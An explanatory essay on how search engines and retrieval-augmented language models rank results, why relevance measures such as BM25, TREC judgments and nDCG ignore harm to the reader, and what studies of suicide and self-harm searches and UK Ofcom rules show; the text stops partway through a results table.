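# Search relevance and user safety, from web search to retrieval-augmented language models

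## What search engines and grounded language models do with a question

A search engine takes a few words from a user and returns documents from a large collection, with the most relevant first. Relevance is how well a document fits the subject of a query, as judged by a human assessor or estimated by a program. Developers have mostly tuned and evaluated search engines on relevance. It is a sensible measure for a library catalogue, but it does not measure whether a document is good for the person who asked. When the question concerns medication, debt or suicidal thoughts, a page can match the query very well and still harm the reader.

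Language models have added a second step to search by writing something new from the highest-ranked results. In 2024 Google began placing an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, above many of its search results, and chat assistants now commonly run a search before they reply. An AI system whose answers draw on retrieved documents is called a grounded system.

The machinery is easiest to follow with a single question. Suppose somebody types "does honey help a cough".

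### The index and the keyword score

A search engine does most of its work before a question arrives. Google's guide to how Search works divides the job into crawling (programs download pages), indexing (Google analyses the pages and stores what it finds) and serving (machines look up the pages that match a query). The basic data structure is an inverted index, which resembles the index at the back of a book. *A first take at building an inverted index*, from a 2008 textbook, describes how to split every document into words, reduce variants to one form so that "coughs" and "cough" count as the same word, sort the words, and store beside each one a list of the documents that contain it and a count of those documents. For the honey question, the engine fetches the lists for "honey", "help" and "cough" and merges them.

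The merged list may contain many thousands of pages, so the engine orders them with a ranking function, a formula or model that scores each document for the query. The classic keyword formula is BM25, which Robertson and Zaragoza (2009) derive in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* from a theory of probable relevance. A document's BM25 score is the sum of one number for each query word it contains.

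Rare words count for more. If 10,000 pages out of a million contain "honey" and 400,000 contain "help", the usual formula gives "honey" a weight of about 4.6 and "help" about 0.4. Repetition also counts, but with diminishing returns. The word's weight is multiplied by tf/(k + tf), where tf is the number of times the word occurs on the page and k is a constant that the engineer picks. With k set to 1, one mention gives a page half of the word's full weight, three mentions give three quarters and nine give nine tenths, so a page that repeats "honey" two hundred times gains almost nothing over a page that repeats it twenty times. Long pages contain more of every word, perhaps because the author is long-winded, which is a reason to discount the extra mentions, or perhaps because the page covers more material, which is a reason not to. BM25 therefore corrects partially for length, and a parameter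 sets how much.

Words outside the query add nothing to a page's score. Robertson and Zaragoza defend this as the reasonable default because, without further evidence, nobody can tell whether another word makes a page more or less relevant. Suppose a page about honey warns that babies should not have it before their first birthday because it can carry the spores that cause infant botulism. For this query, the words "babies" and "botulism" don't raise the page's score, and they lower it slightly by making the page longer.

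The score is also useful for little besides ordering documents. The derivation of BM25 drops every component that does not affect their order, and Robertson and Zaragoza warn that one cannot easily recover an actual probability of relevance from the score. The top page, though the best match in the collection, may still be a poor one, and one cannot tell this from the score alone.

### Matching by meaning

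A keyword formula fails when the page and the query use different words for the same thing. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the passage with the answer uses the word "villain". They address this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They use one network for questions and another for passages, and each outputs 768 numbers. The system computes the lists for all 21 million passages in advance. When a question comes in, the system computes its list and looks for the passages with the highest scores, where a score is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The honey question can then match a passage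 about a spoonful of something sweet for a tickly throat, even if the passage never uses the word "cough".

Karpukhin and colleagues trained the networks to learn which texts belong together by pairing questions with a passage that contains the answer and contrasting it with passages that do not, including some that BM25 had ranked highly for their matching words. On a set of real Google queries, the networks' top 20 passages included one with the answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on another set, 68.8% to 63.2%, because people wrote each question while looking at the passage and so reused its words. The researchers also added the two scores together to produce a single ranking, which helped on some sets and hurt on others.

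In each case, a passage counts as a success if it contains the answer. That is enough for trivia questions, but it also means that a passage containing "yes, it does" counts as a success for the honey question, no matter who is asking.

A retriever is a component that selects documents for a query by keywords, embeddings or both. Commercial search engines add much more. Google's guide to its ranking systems lists the links between pages, several models that match concepts instead of words, and systems meant to raise authoritative pages and demote low-quality ones. The user's location and language also affect the results. Some of these inputs are harm-aware signals, meaning that they reflect possible harm as well as the match to the query. The output is still a ranked list of titles, addresses and a line or two from each page, for the user to pick from.

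### Handing the documents to a language model

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, passes the top of that list to a language model. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who connected the embedding retriever just described to a model that writes text. They trained the two parts together, ran the writing model on one retrieved passage at a time and weighted the results by the retriever's scores. The standard arrangement today is plainer. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write it as

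r = G(i ⊕ Dₖ ⊕ q)

or, in words, response = G(instruction, documents, query). The parts are these:

- q is the query, here "does honey help a cough".
- Dₖ is the set of k documents that the retriever ranked highest. An and colleagues used BM25 to pick the top five out of some 20.5 million paragraphs from Wikipedia.
- i is the instruction, which the operator of the system writes and the user normally never sees. Their sample reads "Answer the following question. You should only use the following documents."
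- ⊕ is a template that pastes the three pieces into one long text. It has nothing to do with addition.
- G is the generator, the language model that continues from that text.
- r is the response, the one thing the user is sure to see.

Without the documents, the formula becomes r = G(i′ ⊕ q), where i′ is a different instruction. This describes an ordinary chatbot, which answers from what training stored in its parameters.

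Two features of this set-up matter for safety. First, the generator receives only the top k documents, regardless of their quality. If k is five, an excellent page in sixth place has no influence on the answer, and five poor pages are included if they are the best available. Second, the generator can use material that is not in the documents. When Lewis and colleagues looked at questions for which no retrieved document contained the correct answer, their model still got 11.8% of them right by drawing on its training. This can help with factual questions, but it also means that a sentence in a grounded answer may come from no document at all. An and colleagues saw models add their own material even when given the sample instruction above.

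Google says in its guide for website owners that AI Overviews and its chat-like AI Mode use RAG, built on the core ranking systems of ordinary Search. They also use what Google calls query fan-out, in which the model writes several related queries and runs them alongside the user's own. For "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", Google's examples include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". For the honey question, a fan-out query about children would probably bring in the warning about babies, while one about the best kind of honey might not.

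### On the subject, useful, correct, safe

"A good result" can mean at least four things. A document is on the subject if it concerns what the query is about. It is useful, in a narrow sense, if the reader comes away with an answer. It is correct if that answer is true. It is safe for this reader to act on if following its advice would not hurt the person who asked or the person they are asking for. The table covers five imaginary pages that might come up when the parent of a coughing eight-month-old types the honey question.

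| Page | On the subject | Useful | Correct | Safe for this reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A history of honey in folk medicine | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "Honey does nothing for a cough" | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "Honey cures whooping cough, so skip the doctor" | yes | yes | no | no |
| "A spoonful of honey at bedtime eases a cough" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The same advice, with a line on babies under one | yes | yes | yes | yes |

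Whether a page is correct does not reliably show whether it is safe. Every statement on the fourth page is true, a careful assessor could give it full marks, and it is good advice for most people who type those words. It is a harmful document only for readers with a baby, where "harmful" means that believing the document would lead the reader towards injury or a worse decision. The second page is wrong but does this family no harm.

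Measurements show the gaps between the first three properties. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024) tested several search engines on yes-or-no health questions and checked the pages they returned. Between 60 and 70% of the results gave the correct answer. Most of the others gave no clear answer, though many of these were on topic. Excluding pages with no clear answer raised the figure to between 80 and 90%, so roughly one in every five to ten pages that gave an answer gave the wrong one. A yes-or-no answer key can't measure the fourth property, because the key is the same for every reader.

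Safety for this reader is hard to score partly because the query rarely describes the reader. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, treats this as the basic condition of search. Someone who types "nuclear waste dumping" into an academic search engine probably wants several detailed documents and would prefer reputable sources, but the engine receives only those three words. Similarly, the five-word honey query does not include the word "baby".

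### From a list of sources to one answer

When a search engine returns a ranked list, the user makes the final selection. The parent sees a hospital's name next to a honey seller's, opens a couple of pages, and may notice that one has a warning and the other does not. When a model generates an answer, it makes that selection for the user. *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021), which predates AI Overviews, described this as a trade-off in which users seem to prefer direct answers, but the move towards them has drawbacks for both users and developers.

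Users could still check the sources, but few do. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults, from March 2025. Users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of the pages with an overview and 16% of the others. These figures are observational, and queries that trigger an overview may also need fewer clicks, though the differences remained when the researchers controlled for the wording of the query and each user's habits. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which draws on the same data, reports that 60% of searches beginning with a question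 word produced a summary, compared with 18% of all searches. The median summary was 67 words long, which leaves little room for exceptions.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided self-selection by running a field experiment. Users installed a browser extension that, at random, either kept AI Overviews or removed them. Over two weeks, the appearance of an overview cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without any click by 34.5%, the two wrote in ProMarket. For many searches, then, people read only the summary. PPC Land reported that the 1,065 participants, all on desktop Chrome, did not find search any better with the overviews.

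The single answer can also change when the same question is asked again. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 responses from generative search engines and found that two answers to the same prompt named a different first item 32% of the time. They were studying how to measure visibility, not medical advice, so the figure does not carry over to the honey question. Still, a user who asks only once cannot see how the answer would have varied.

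The change also has benefits. A generator can respond with a question about the patient's age, which a list of links cannot do, and it can open with the warning about babies even if only one of its five documents contains it. But it can also leave the warning out, for example because the retriever didn't supply it or the parent didn't mention a baby.

A search engine or grounded system can return a result that fits the question but is bad for the person who asked it. Does the harm come from the ranking, the generated answer, or information missing from the query? How much of it do relevance scores, and the harm-aware signals that engineers have added to them, detect?

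## How relevance was defined and measured, from Cranfield to TREC

Relevance scores can reflect harm only if somebody considered harm when producing them. The people who designed the first tests of search systems, in the 1950s and 1960s, had no particular reason to consider it. They were arguing about how to index scientific papers, and their best-known test used papers about aircraft.

### Cranfield

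Cyril Cleverdon was the librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England. *On the history of evaluation in IR* (Robertson, 2008) describes the field he entered as a philosophical dispute. (IR is information retrieval, the academic name for search.) Each indexing scheme came with a theory of how human knowledge is organised, and its supporters argued from principle or from anecdote. Cleverdon decided to test the schemes against each other. In his first project, published in 1962, experts indexed 18,000 papers under four rival schemes, and searchers used the resulting indexes to search for 1,200 questions. Each question came from someone who had written a paper in the collection, and a search succeeded if it found that paper.

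The four schemes did about equally well. One of them rose from last place to first when the team changed how its index cards worked, which suggests that the philosophy behind a scheme was not decisive. Critics said that the questions were unrealistic and that finding one known paper was a poor test. The test also measured only recall, the share of the relevant documents that a search finds, and ignored precision, the share of the documents found that are relevant.

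Cleverdon's second project dealt with the last two complaints by giving every question a full list of relevant papers. According to Sanderson, the team collected 1,400 papers from the reference lists of about 200 recent ones, and asked the recent papers' authors to write down the question their work addressed. *Test Collections*, a set of UMBC lecture slides, reproduces one question about "aeroelastic models of heated high speed aircraft". The authors graded their own references from 1 to 5 for relevance to their question. Students then checked every paper against every question, and the authors judged any other papers the students thought might be relevant.

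The result was a test collection in its modern form, made up of documents, queries, and relevance judgments. A relevance judgment is an assessor's recorded grade for a document on a query. A researcher can test a new system by running the queries on the documents and comparing the output with the judgments, without involving users.

That convenience rests on assumptions that Voorhees sets out in a lecture, *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*. The method assumes that similarity of subject can stand in for relevance, that all relevant documents are equally desirable, and that the relevance of one does not depend on the others. It also assumes that the user's need stays the same and that one set of judgments can represent everybody who might ask. The last assumption did little damage at Cranfield, because the engineer who asked the question also judged the papers. It matters far more for the honey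 question, which people ask on behalf of very different patients.

### TREC and the imaginary report

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the method in 1992 for its Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which still runs every year. Its first collections held between 500,000 and a million documents, mostly news, so nobody could check each document against every question. TREC used pooling instead. Research teams run the questions through their own systems and send in ranked lists. NIST merges the top 100 or so documents from each list, and assessors judge only that pool, in an order that hides the rankings. Documents outside the pool are counted as not relevant.

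Pooling could be unfair to a system that finds relevant documents no other system finds. Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, report a check by Zobel, who re-scored each system in the fifth TREC without the relevant documents that it alone had contributed. Those documents had raised a system's score by 0.5% on average and 3.5% at most. Pooling seems to have been good enough for comparing systems on collections of that size.

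The assessors also needed a definition of "relevant". NIST's *Data – English Relevance Judgements* (2000) tells them to imagine writing a report on the topic and to judge a document relevant if they "would use the information contained in the document in the report". Each document is judged either relevant or not, and one usable sentence is enough to make a long document relevant. Each topic came with a paragraph that narrowed the definition, usually by subject. For a topic on oil exploration near the Falkland Islands, any document that discussed such exploration was relevant, but documents about exploration on the South American mainland were not.

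The rule suited the user TREC had in mind, an information analyst who searches on someone else's behalf and wants to find every relevant document. Most of NIST's assessors are retired intelligence analysts, and Sanderson recalls a member of the UK intelligence community telling him that his organisation used the same definition. The definition was lenient, and when Sormunen re-graded the documents for 38 topics, about half of those TREC had accepted were only marginally relevant.

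But somebody writing a report is not going to act on the documents. A report on honey and coughs might use the previous section's imaginary page, which reads "Honey cures whooping cough, so skip the doctor", as an example of bad advice, and an assessor could mark the page relevant in good faith. The rule does not cover whether a document is true or what a reader who believes it might do.

TREC has since moved to graded judgments, but assessors still consider how a report writer would use a document. In RAGTIME, a recent TREC task in which systems write reports with citations from news in four languages, assessors grade each document as "not relevant", "topical", "valuable" or "very valuable". A very valuable document is one that the writer would cite early, perhaps on the first page. Assessors also check whether each cited document supports the sentence that cites it. Soboroff and Awad acknowledge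 that assessors do not try to establish whether the sentence is true. A sentence therefore passes if it faithfully repeats a false claim from a relevant page and cites that page.

### Wider senses of relevance

Researchers saw early on that subject match alone was a narrow definition of relevance. Cooper wanted to distinguish relevance from utility, which is what the user gets out of a document, and suggested that the credibility of the source should count towards utility. According to Sanderson, the builders of test collections largely ignored such suggestions for decades.

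Saracevic (2007), reviewing thirty years of writing on the concept, ends up with five kinds of relevance:

- **System relevance** holds between a query and whatever the algorithm retrieves for it.
- **Topical relevance** holds when the document is about the subject of the query.
- **Cognitive relevance** depends on what the user already knows, and so on whether the document is informative, new and of good quality.
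- **Situational relevance** depends on the task or decision that the user faces.
- **Affective relevance** depends on the user's goals and emotions, with satisfaction as one sign of it.

The page that recommends a spoonful of honey with no warning about babies fails the parent of the eight-month-old only on situational relevance, because the parent's task is to treat a baby. It probably does well on affective relevance, since it gives the parent something to do.

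Harm therefore fits most naturally under situational relevance. Saracevic cites a doctor, Hersh, who argued along these lines in 1994 that topical relevance is "ineffective for measuring the impact that systems have on users", and proposed a situational definition for medicine. But the criteria in Saracevic's summary, such as informativeness, usefulness in making decisions and satisfaction, are all degrees of benefit, and none covers a document that leaves its reader worse off.

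Saracevic blames both the people who built search engines and the people who studied users for how little the wider senses of relevance influenced the systems. The builders took the attitude "Tell us what to do and we will do it", and the user researchers could not turn their findings into anything an algorithm could compute. Topical relevance was already hard to work with, though it was the simplest kind.

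### The probability ranking principle

Perhaps the omission is in the underlying theory of ranking. Its central idea is the probability ranking principle, which the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Retrieval* gives in full. Under this principle, a system serves its user best when it ranks documents in decreasing order of their probability of relevance to that user, estimated as accurately as the available data allow.

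The probability ranking principle orders documents by their probability of relevance. This makes sense if the aim is to show as many relevant documents as possible, because the expected number of relevant documents in the top ten is the sum of their ten probabilities, which is largest when the ten most probable documents are chosen. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle holds under certain assumptions and fails without them. The main difficulty he found is that it treats each document independently of the rest.

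Suppose, for example, that 90% of the people who ask the honey question want general advice and 10% want advice about a baby, and that each page serves only one group. Every general page has a 0.9 probability of relevance and every baby page 0.1. The principle fills the top ten with general pages, for an expected 9.0 relevant documents, but one user in ten gets no relevant results. Replacing one general page with a baby page lowers the expected number to 8.2 but gives every user at least one relevant result. Chen and Karger argue more generally in *Less is More* that the principle is optimal for collecting relevant documents but can be the wrong rule for a user who needs only a few.

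None of this rules out considering harm. Robertson's wording is "probability of relevance or usefulness", and a page whose advice makes a baby ill is not useful to the parent who reads it. *When is the probability ranking principle suboptimal?* (1992) connects the principle to maximising the user's expected utility, which can be negative.

*Probabilistic Retrieval* assigns one penalty for showing a page that is not relevant and another for withholding one that is. If the penalties are equal, an assumption the chapter calls "not so reasonable", the system should show any page whose probability of relevance is above one half. If the penalty for showing an irrelevant page is four times the penalty for withholding a relevant one, the threshold rises to 0.8. Because the penalties are the same for every page, raising the one for showing irrelevant pages shortens the list without changing its order.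 That penalty also doesn't apply to the dangerous honey page, which is relevant by TREC's rule. Harm can change the order only if the expected penalty for it differs from page to page.

Here is the smallest version of that, again with made-up numbers. Score each page by

p(useful) − c × p(harm)

where c is the number of useful answers that one case of harm cancels out. Page A has a 0.9 chance of being useful to whoever asked and a 0.2 chance of harming them. Page B has a 0.7 chance of being useful and a 0.01 chance of harm.

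| c | Score of page A | Score of page B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.69 | A |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.68 | B |
| 10 | −1.10 | 0.60 | B |

The pages swap ranks at c = 0.20/0.19, or about 1.05, so A ranks first only if a case of harm is at most slightly worse than a useful answer is good. That might be a fair valuation for a query about removing stains. For infant botulism, c should be far higher, so B ranks first whatever the exact value of c.

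The theory can therefore accommodate harm with one extra term, but relevance judgments do not record the p(harm) it would need, and p(harm) depends on who is asking. Robertson and Belkin (1978), in *Ranking in Principle*, found a related difficulty when they tried to combine the probability of relevance with the degree of relevance. They concluded that the only general solution would be to explore how every possible ranking affects the user. Ten documents can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, though they thought practical approximations were possible.

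### Scoring a ranked list

Test collections have the same gap, and there one can see exactly where it sits. The usual measure today is nDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Indicators of IR Performance*, argued that TREC's yes-or-no judgments gave a sloppy system as much credit as an excellent one, and wanted a score that rewards putting the best documents first. In the version that *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation* (2022) sets out, with logarithms to base 2, it works like this:

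DCG = sum over positions of (2^grade − 1) / log₂(position + 1)

nDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible order)

The numerator of the first fraction is the gain. A grade of 3 gives a gain of 7, a grade of 2 gives 3, and a grade of 0 gives 0. The denominator is the discount, which is 1 in first place, 1.58 in second and 2 in third.

Suppose an assessor grades three pages only on how well they match the honey question. The page that recommends a spoonful at bedtime but doesn't warn about babies gets a 3, a duller page that includes the warning gets a 2, and a page about beekeeping gets a 0. For the parent of a baby, the page graded 3 is the harmful one.

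| What the engine does | Grades in order | DCG | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the harmful page first | 3, 2, 0 | 7 + 3/1.58 + 0 = 8.89 | 1 |
| Moves the harmful page to third place | 2, 0, 3 | 3 + 0 + 7/2 = 6.5 | 0.73 |
| Removes the harmful page | 2, 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0.34 |

The list's score falls as the list becomes safer for this parent. Removing documents lowers the score most because Järvelin and Kekäläinen compute the best possible order from all known relevant documents, including those the engine left out.

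If the assessor had instead followed instructions to give harmful pages a zero, the best possible DCG would be 3, the list with the harmful page in third place would score 1, and the list with it first would score 0.63. The same formula would then give the higher score to the list that places the harmful page lower, reversing the earlier result. To that extent, the omission lies in what the assessors were told to judge.

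The scale is also part of the problem. Järvelin and Kekäläinen's grades run from 0, for no value, to 3, so a page can't be graded worse than worthless. A harmful page graded 0 counts the same as the page about beekeeping, and swapping the two doesn't change the score. Järvelin and Kekäläinen knew that a measure could subtract points, since they discuss one from 1990 that lowers a system's score for irrelevant documents. Adding negative grades to the formula above would create only a small penalty, because a grade of −3 gives a gain of 2⁻³ − 1, or −0.875, while a grade of 3 gives +7. Using the grade itself as the gain, which *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (2015) lists as the other usual choice, would at least make the two equal in size. *A Blueprint of IR Evaluation Integrating Task and User Characteristics* (2023) multiplies relevance by a usability factor between 0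 and 1, which can remove the credit for an unusable page but can't turn it into a penalty.

An engine can also score a perfect nDCG of 1 with poor results, because the measure compares its ranking with the best possible one for that query. Sanderson describes a case from Al-Maskari and colleagues in which one query has three highly relevant documents and another has three partially relevant ones. Both lists are in the best possible order, so both score 1.

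### Clicks and learned rankers

Commercial search engines adopted graded judgments for their internal tests. Sanderson found published evidence of a six-point scale at Microsoft, a five-point scale at Yahoo from "Perfect" to "Bad", and a "graduated scale" at Google. Under Google's current guidelines, raters give two separate scores.

These grades then became training data for learned rankers. A learned ranker is a model that takes many facts about a page, such as its BM25 score and the links pointing to it, and learns from graded examples how to weigh them. Robertson remarks in his history that a doctoral student who applies machine learning to ranking today is "in thrall to an experimental tradition founded by a librarian". *Direct Optimization of Ranking Measures* (2007) trains such a model to maximise nDCG itself, on the grounds that nDCG is generally agreed to be "a good model of a person's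 judgment of a search engine". If the three honey pages were training examples, moving the harmful page down to third place would lower the score from 1 to 0.73, so training discourages that change. An instruction that began as a way to compare systems in a laboratory therefore affects what the public sees.

Clicks are much cheaper to collect than assessors' judgments, but they need correcting because people look at the top of the page more than the bottom. Suppose 90 users look at the first result and 27 click on it, while 30 look at the fifth and 15 click. The first result has more clicks, but only 30% of the people who saw it clicked, compared with 50% for the fifth. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) estimates relevance from clicks along these lines, then uses nDCG to check the resulting rankings against human ratings, so human ratings remain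 the standard.

Clicks are unlikely to reveal harm that assessors miss, because users click before reading the page. A click means that the title and line of text in the search result looked promising, and "Honey cures whooping cough" may look more promising than a careful page from a hospital.

Programs have recently begun to help judge relevance too. NIST estimates that the work for a typical TREC task takes six contractors two to four weeks, which is a strong incentive to automate. For some judgments in NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track*, the assessors never saw documents that an automatic judge called UMBRELA had rated below 1. This saves labour, but the filter still selects documents by relevance.

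### Voorhees's defence

People have attacked the Cranfield method since it began, often for leaving out the user. In *The Evolution of Cranfield* (2019), Voorhees replies that the method has greatly improved search in practice, largely because of its limitations. She argues that ranking documents for a topic is close enough to what real users do to be informative, and abstract enough to be cheap and widely applicable. She had already argued in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2002) that test collections let researchers control what varies, so an experiment can detect smaller differences for less money than a study with live users. The blogger at The Noisy Channel, who wanted tests that account for user interaction, conceded in *Ellen Voorhees Defends Cranfield* (2008) that his side had not come up with a plausible task that researchers could evaluate efficiently.

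Voorhees also addresses the most common complaint, that assessors disagree. She took three independent sets of judgments for 48 TREC topics and ranked the competing systems with different combinations of them. The scores changed, but the order of the systems stayed much the same. Lesk and Salton had found the same in the 1960s with three versions of one search engine. Voorhees argues that, since the purpose is to compare systems, differences between judgments matter only if they change the comparison.

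This is convincing about random disagreement, but her assessors shared a definition of relevance, and replacing one assessor with another will not reveal what that definition leaves out. By her own criterion, the omission can matter. In the honey illustration, an engine that puts the harmful page first beats a safer engine by 1 to 0.73 when assessors grade only the match, but loses by 0.63 to 1 when harmful pages get a zero. The illustration uses three invented pages, so it cannot show how often this happens with real ones.

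Averaging makes the problem harder to notice. TREC weights all topics equally, so with fifty topics, a fall from 1 to 0.73 on one of them lowers the mean by about 0.005. A system could return dangerous results for one health question with almost no effect on its overall score, even if the grades reflected harm.

Her argument about cost does explain why test collections left out harm for so long. An assessor needs only the topic and the document to judge whether the document is on the subject, but judging whether it is harmful also requires some knowledge of medicine and of the reader. Still, the simplicity that Voorhees praises makes this omission fairly easy to address, because researchers can keep the documents and queries and add another set of judgments. The TREC health track later did this and scored harmful documents separately.

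## Suicide and self-harm searches: what engines returned and what UK rules now ask

Test collections left out harm, so the first people to measure it in web search were mostly psychiatrists and public health researchers. They searched for words that a person in danger might use, opened the results and recorded what kind of page each was. They chose suicide because doctors had begun to report patients who had looked for information online before an attempt.

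### Twelve queries in 2007

Biddle, Donovan and colleagues (2008), in *Suicide and the internet*, ran 12 queries in May 2007 on the four most popular search engines in the UK (Google, Yahoo, MSN and Ask). Users rarely look past the first page, so the team took the first ten results of each of the 48 searches, which gave 480 hits from 240 sites. Two researchers independently sorted the hits into 14 categories and agreed on 89% of them.

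| Kind of page | Hits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated suicide site that encourages, promotes or facilitates suicide | 45 | 9% |
| Dedicated suicide site that describes methods without direct encouragement | 43 | 9% |
| Dedicated suicide site that presents suicide or self-harm as fashionable | 2 | under 1% |
| Information about methods, whether factual or joking | 44 | 9% |
| Prevention or support | 62 | 13% |
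| Forbids or discourages suicide | 59 | 12% |
| Everything else, including academic pages, news, chat rooms and dead links | 225 | 47% |

Dedicated suicide sites made up 90 hits (19%), and the researchers judged that half of these encouraged suicide. The University of Bristol's press release, *Does the internet really influence suicidal behaviour?* (2008), said that people searching for methods were "most likely to come across sites that encourage suicide" rather than sites offering help. The counts do not support this, since 45 hits encouraged suicide while 121 offered help or argued against it. The order of the results supports it somewhat better. The three sites that came up most often were all pro-suicide, and dedicated sites took 25% of the first places with 19% of the hits.

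A site's attitude to suicide is also a poor guide to what its pages contain, and a page written to help can still harm some readers. Just under half of the 480 pages gave some information about methods, including 21% of the prevention and support pages, 55% of the academic and policy pages, and every news report of a suicide.

These searches don't show how the pages affected people, because researchers ran them. Biddle and colleagues point out that suicide rates among 15- to 34-year-olds in England, who used the internet more than other age groups, had been falling since the mid-1990s, while internet use grew rapidly. Any deaths that websites contributed to may have been offset by deaths prevented through online help or other prevention work.

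### Did the queries decide the result?

The psychologist John Grohol objected that the choice of queries had decided the result. He had a point, because eleven of the twelve queries asked about means in some form and only one simply named the subject. Search engines are built to return pages relevant to the query, so pages about methods were the expected result for queries about methods.

Biddle and colleagues took their queries partly from interviews with people who had survived near-fatal suicide attempts and partly from the suggestions that the engines displayed when someone began typing about suicide. The queries are therefore probably realistic for people in acute danger, though they may be unusual among suicide searches as a whole.

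Three other studies help show how much the wording of a query matters. For *Googling Suicide* (2008), Recupero, Harms and Noble put four queries to five search engines in August and September 2006. One query was general and three asked about means. They coded the first 30 results of each search and the sponsored links. Of 373 different pages, they classed 109 as against suicide, 115 as neutral and 41 (11%) as pro-suicide. Pages against suicide outnumbered pro-suicide pages by more than two to one, even though most of the queries asked about means.

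*Googling for Suicide* used only the Italian word for suicide as a search term, on the five engines most popular in Italy. Of 64 pages, four (6%) were openly pro-suicide, eight were against suicide, and 52 were mixed or neutral. *Accessing Suicide-Related Information on the Internet* used records of real searches instead of invented ones. Among the 1,314 pages users opened, only two pro-suicide sites appeared, with 23 and 14 visitors. Some of those visitors had arrived through searches with no evident connection to suicide.

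Openly pro-suicide pages were somewhat rarer for a neutral query (6%) than for sets of mostly dangerous queries (9 to 11%). The comparison is rough because the studies differ in year, language, definition and number of results examined per query. It suggests that Grohol was right that wording affects the results, but that neutral queries can still return these pages.

Results for the same query also vary between engines and over time. In the 2007 study, all four engines received the same twelve queries, and Google returned 29 hits for dedicated suicide sites while MSN returned 16. The gap may partly reflect poor matching, since MSN also returned the most irrelevant or dead pages (31), but it returned the most prevention and support pages too (21). Recupero and colleagues report that two earlier researchers looked through 75 results for a query about means in 2001 and found no instructions.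 When Recupero's team ran the same query on the same engine in December 2005, the seventh result was a page of instructions.

A good match to a dangerous query justifies returning a page of instructions only if matching is the search engine's only responsibility. A crisis charity's page written for people who ask that question is also relevant. When both pages exist, relevance alone gives no strong reason to rank the instructions first. Under the scoring rule p(useful) − c × p(harm), where c is the weight given to harm, any defensible value of c for a death ranks the charity's page first.

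The query is also weak evidence of what the person wants. Biddle and colleagues cite work by Pierre Baume on people who posted about their plans online. Many were ambivalent at first, and their resolve grew as others encouraged them. The same query might come from a frightened parent or a nurse.

The excuse is more persuasive when every page that matches the query is harmful, because the engine can then return only a harmful page, an irrelevant one or no results.

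Biddle and colleagues reasoned that if engines can return such different pages for the same words, it is possible to influence what people find. They suggested helping support sites rise in the results. Unlike the measure that became most familiar to users, this would have changed the order of the results.

### A phone number above the results

Google began showing US users a box with a crisis line above the results of some suicide searches in 2010, and such boxes are now standard on large search engines. Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's communications regulator, describes what should trigger the box and what it should contain.

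The measure should apply both to general queries about suicide or self-harm and to queries that seek specific or practical information about methods. In response, the search engine should prominently display a helpline that is open at all hours to everyone in the UK, along with links to free information and support from a reputable organisation, in words that children can understand. Samaritans, which is free to call at any hour in the UK and Ireland on 116 123, is the kind of helpline Ofcom means. The measure covers general search services with more than 7 million monthly UK users.

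The box is a harm-aware signal, but it affects only the display. The engine shows the box based on the query and leaves the ranking of results unchanged, so a harmful page that ranked first still ranks first. nDCG would not change either, because it scores only the documents in the list, not the box.

Separating the two means the engine does not need to assess any page, which is difficult when, as in the 2007 study, a fifth of prevention and support pages mention methods. Nobody loses access to anything, so a box shown by mistake does little harm. The box also guarantees that help appears prominently. Recupero and colleagues found plenty of supportive pages in 2006, but a user had to pick them out from the rest.

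The weakness of the box is that it appears only when the engine recognises the query. Otherwise, the user gets just the ordinary results. Someone whose words give no sign of danger will not see the box. Someone who uses slang the engine does not recognise will also miss it, unless the engine has some other signal. Users who do see the box can scroll past it to the same results they would have got without it.

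### Thirty terms in 2023

Slang mattered a great deal in the largest of these studies, *One Click Away*, by Jussim, Finkelstein and colleagues. Ofcom commissioned it from the Network Contagion Research Institute, a US research group, and published it in 2024. The researchers chose 30 search terms, ten each for suicide, eating disorders and self-injury without suicidal intent. In March 2023 they ran web, image and video searches for each term on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo and AOL, using a browser with no history and a connection that appeared to come from Manchester. They collected up to 100 links from each of the 450 searches, for a total of 37,647.

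Two coders looked at each link for at most a minute, and others settled disagreements. They classed 22% of the links as promoting self-injury, 22% as prevention, 23% as ambiguous and 33% as unrelated. Links promoting self-injury were about as common near the top of the list, making up 22% of the first five results and 19% of the very first results.

The broad "promoting" category covers posts that glorify, romanticise or normalise self-injury, as well as those that encourage it or give instructions for it. The coders classed direct encouragement and instructions as "extreme", which accounted for 309 links, or 0.8% of the total. Of the 13,054 links returned for the suicide terms, 27 were classed as extreme.

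| Subject of the search | Promoting | Prevention | Ambiguous | Agreement between the first two coders |
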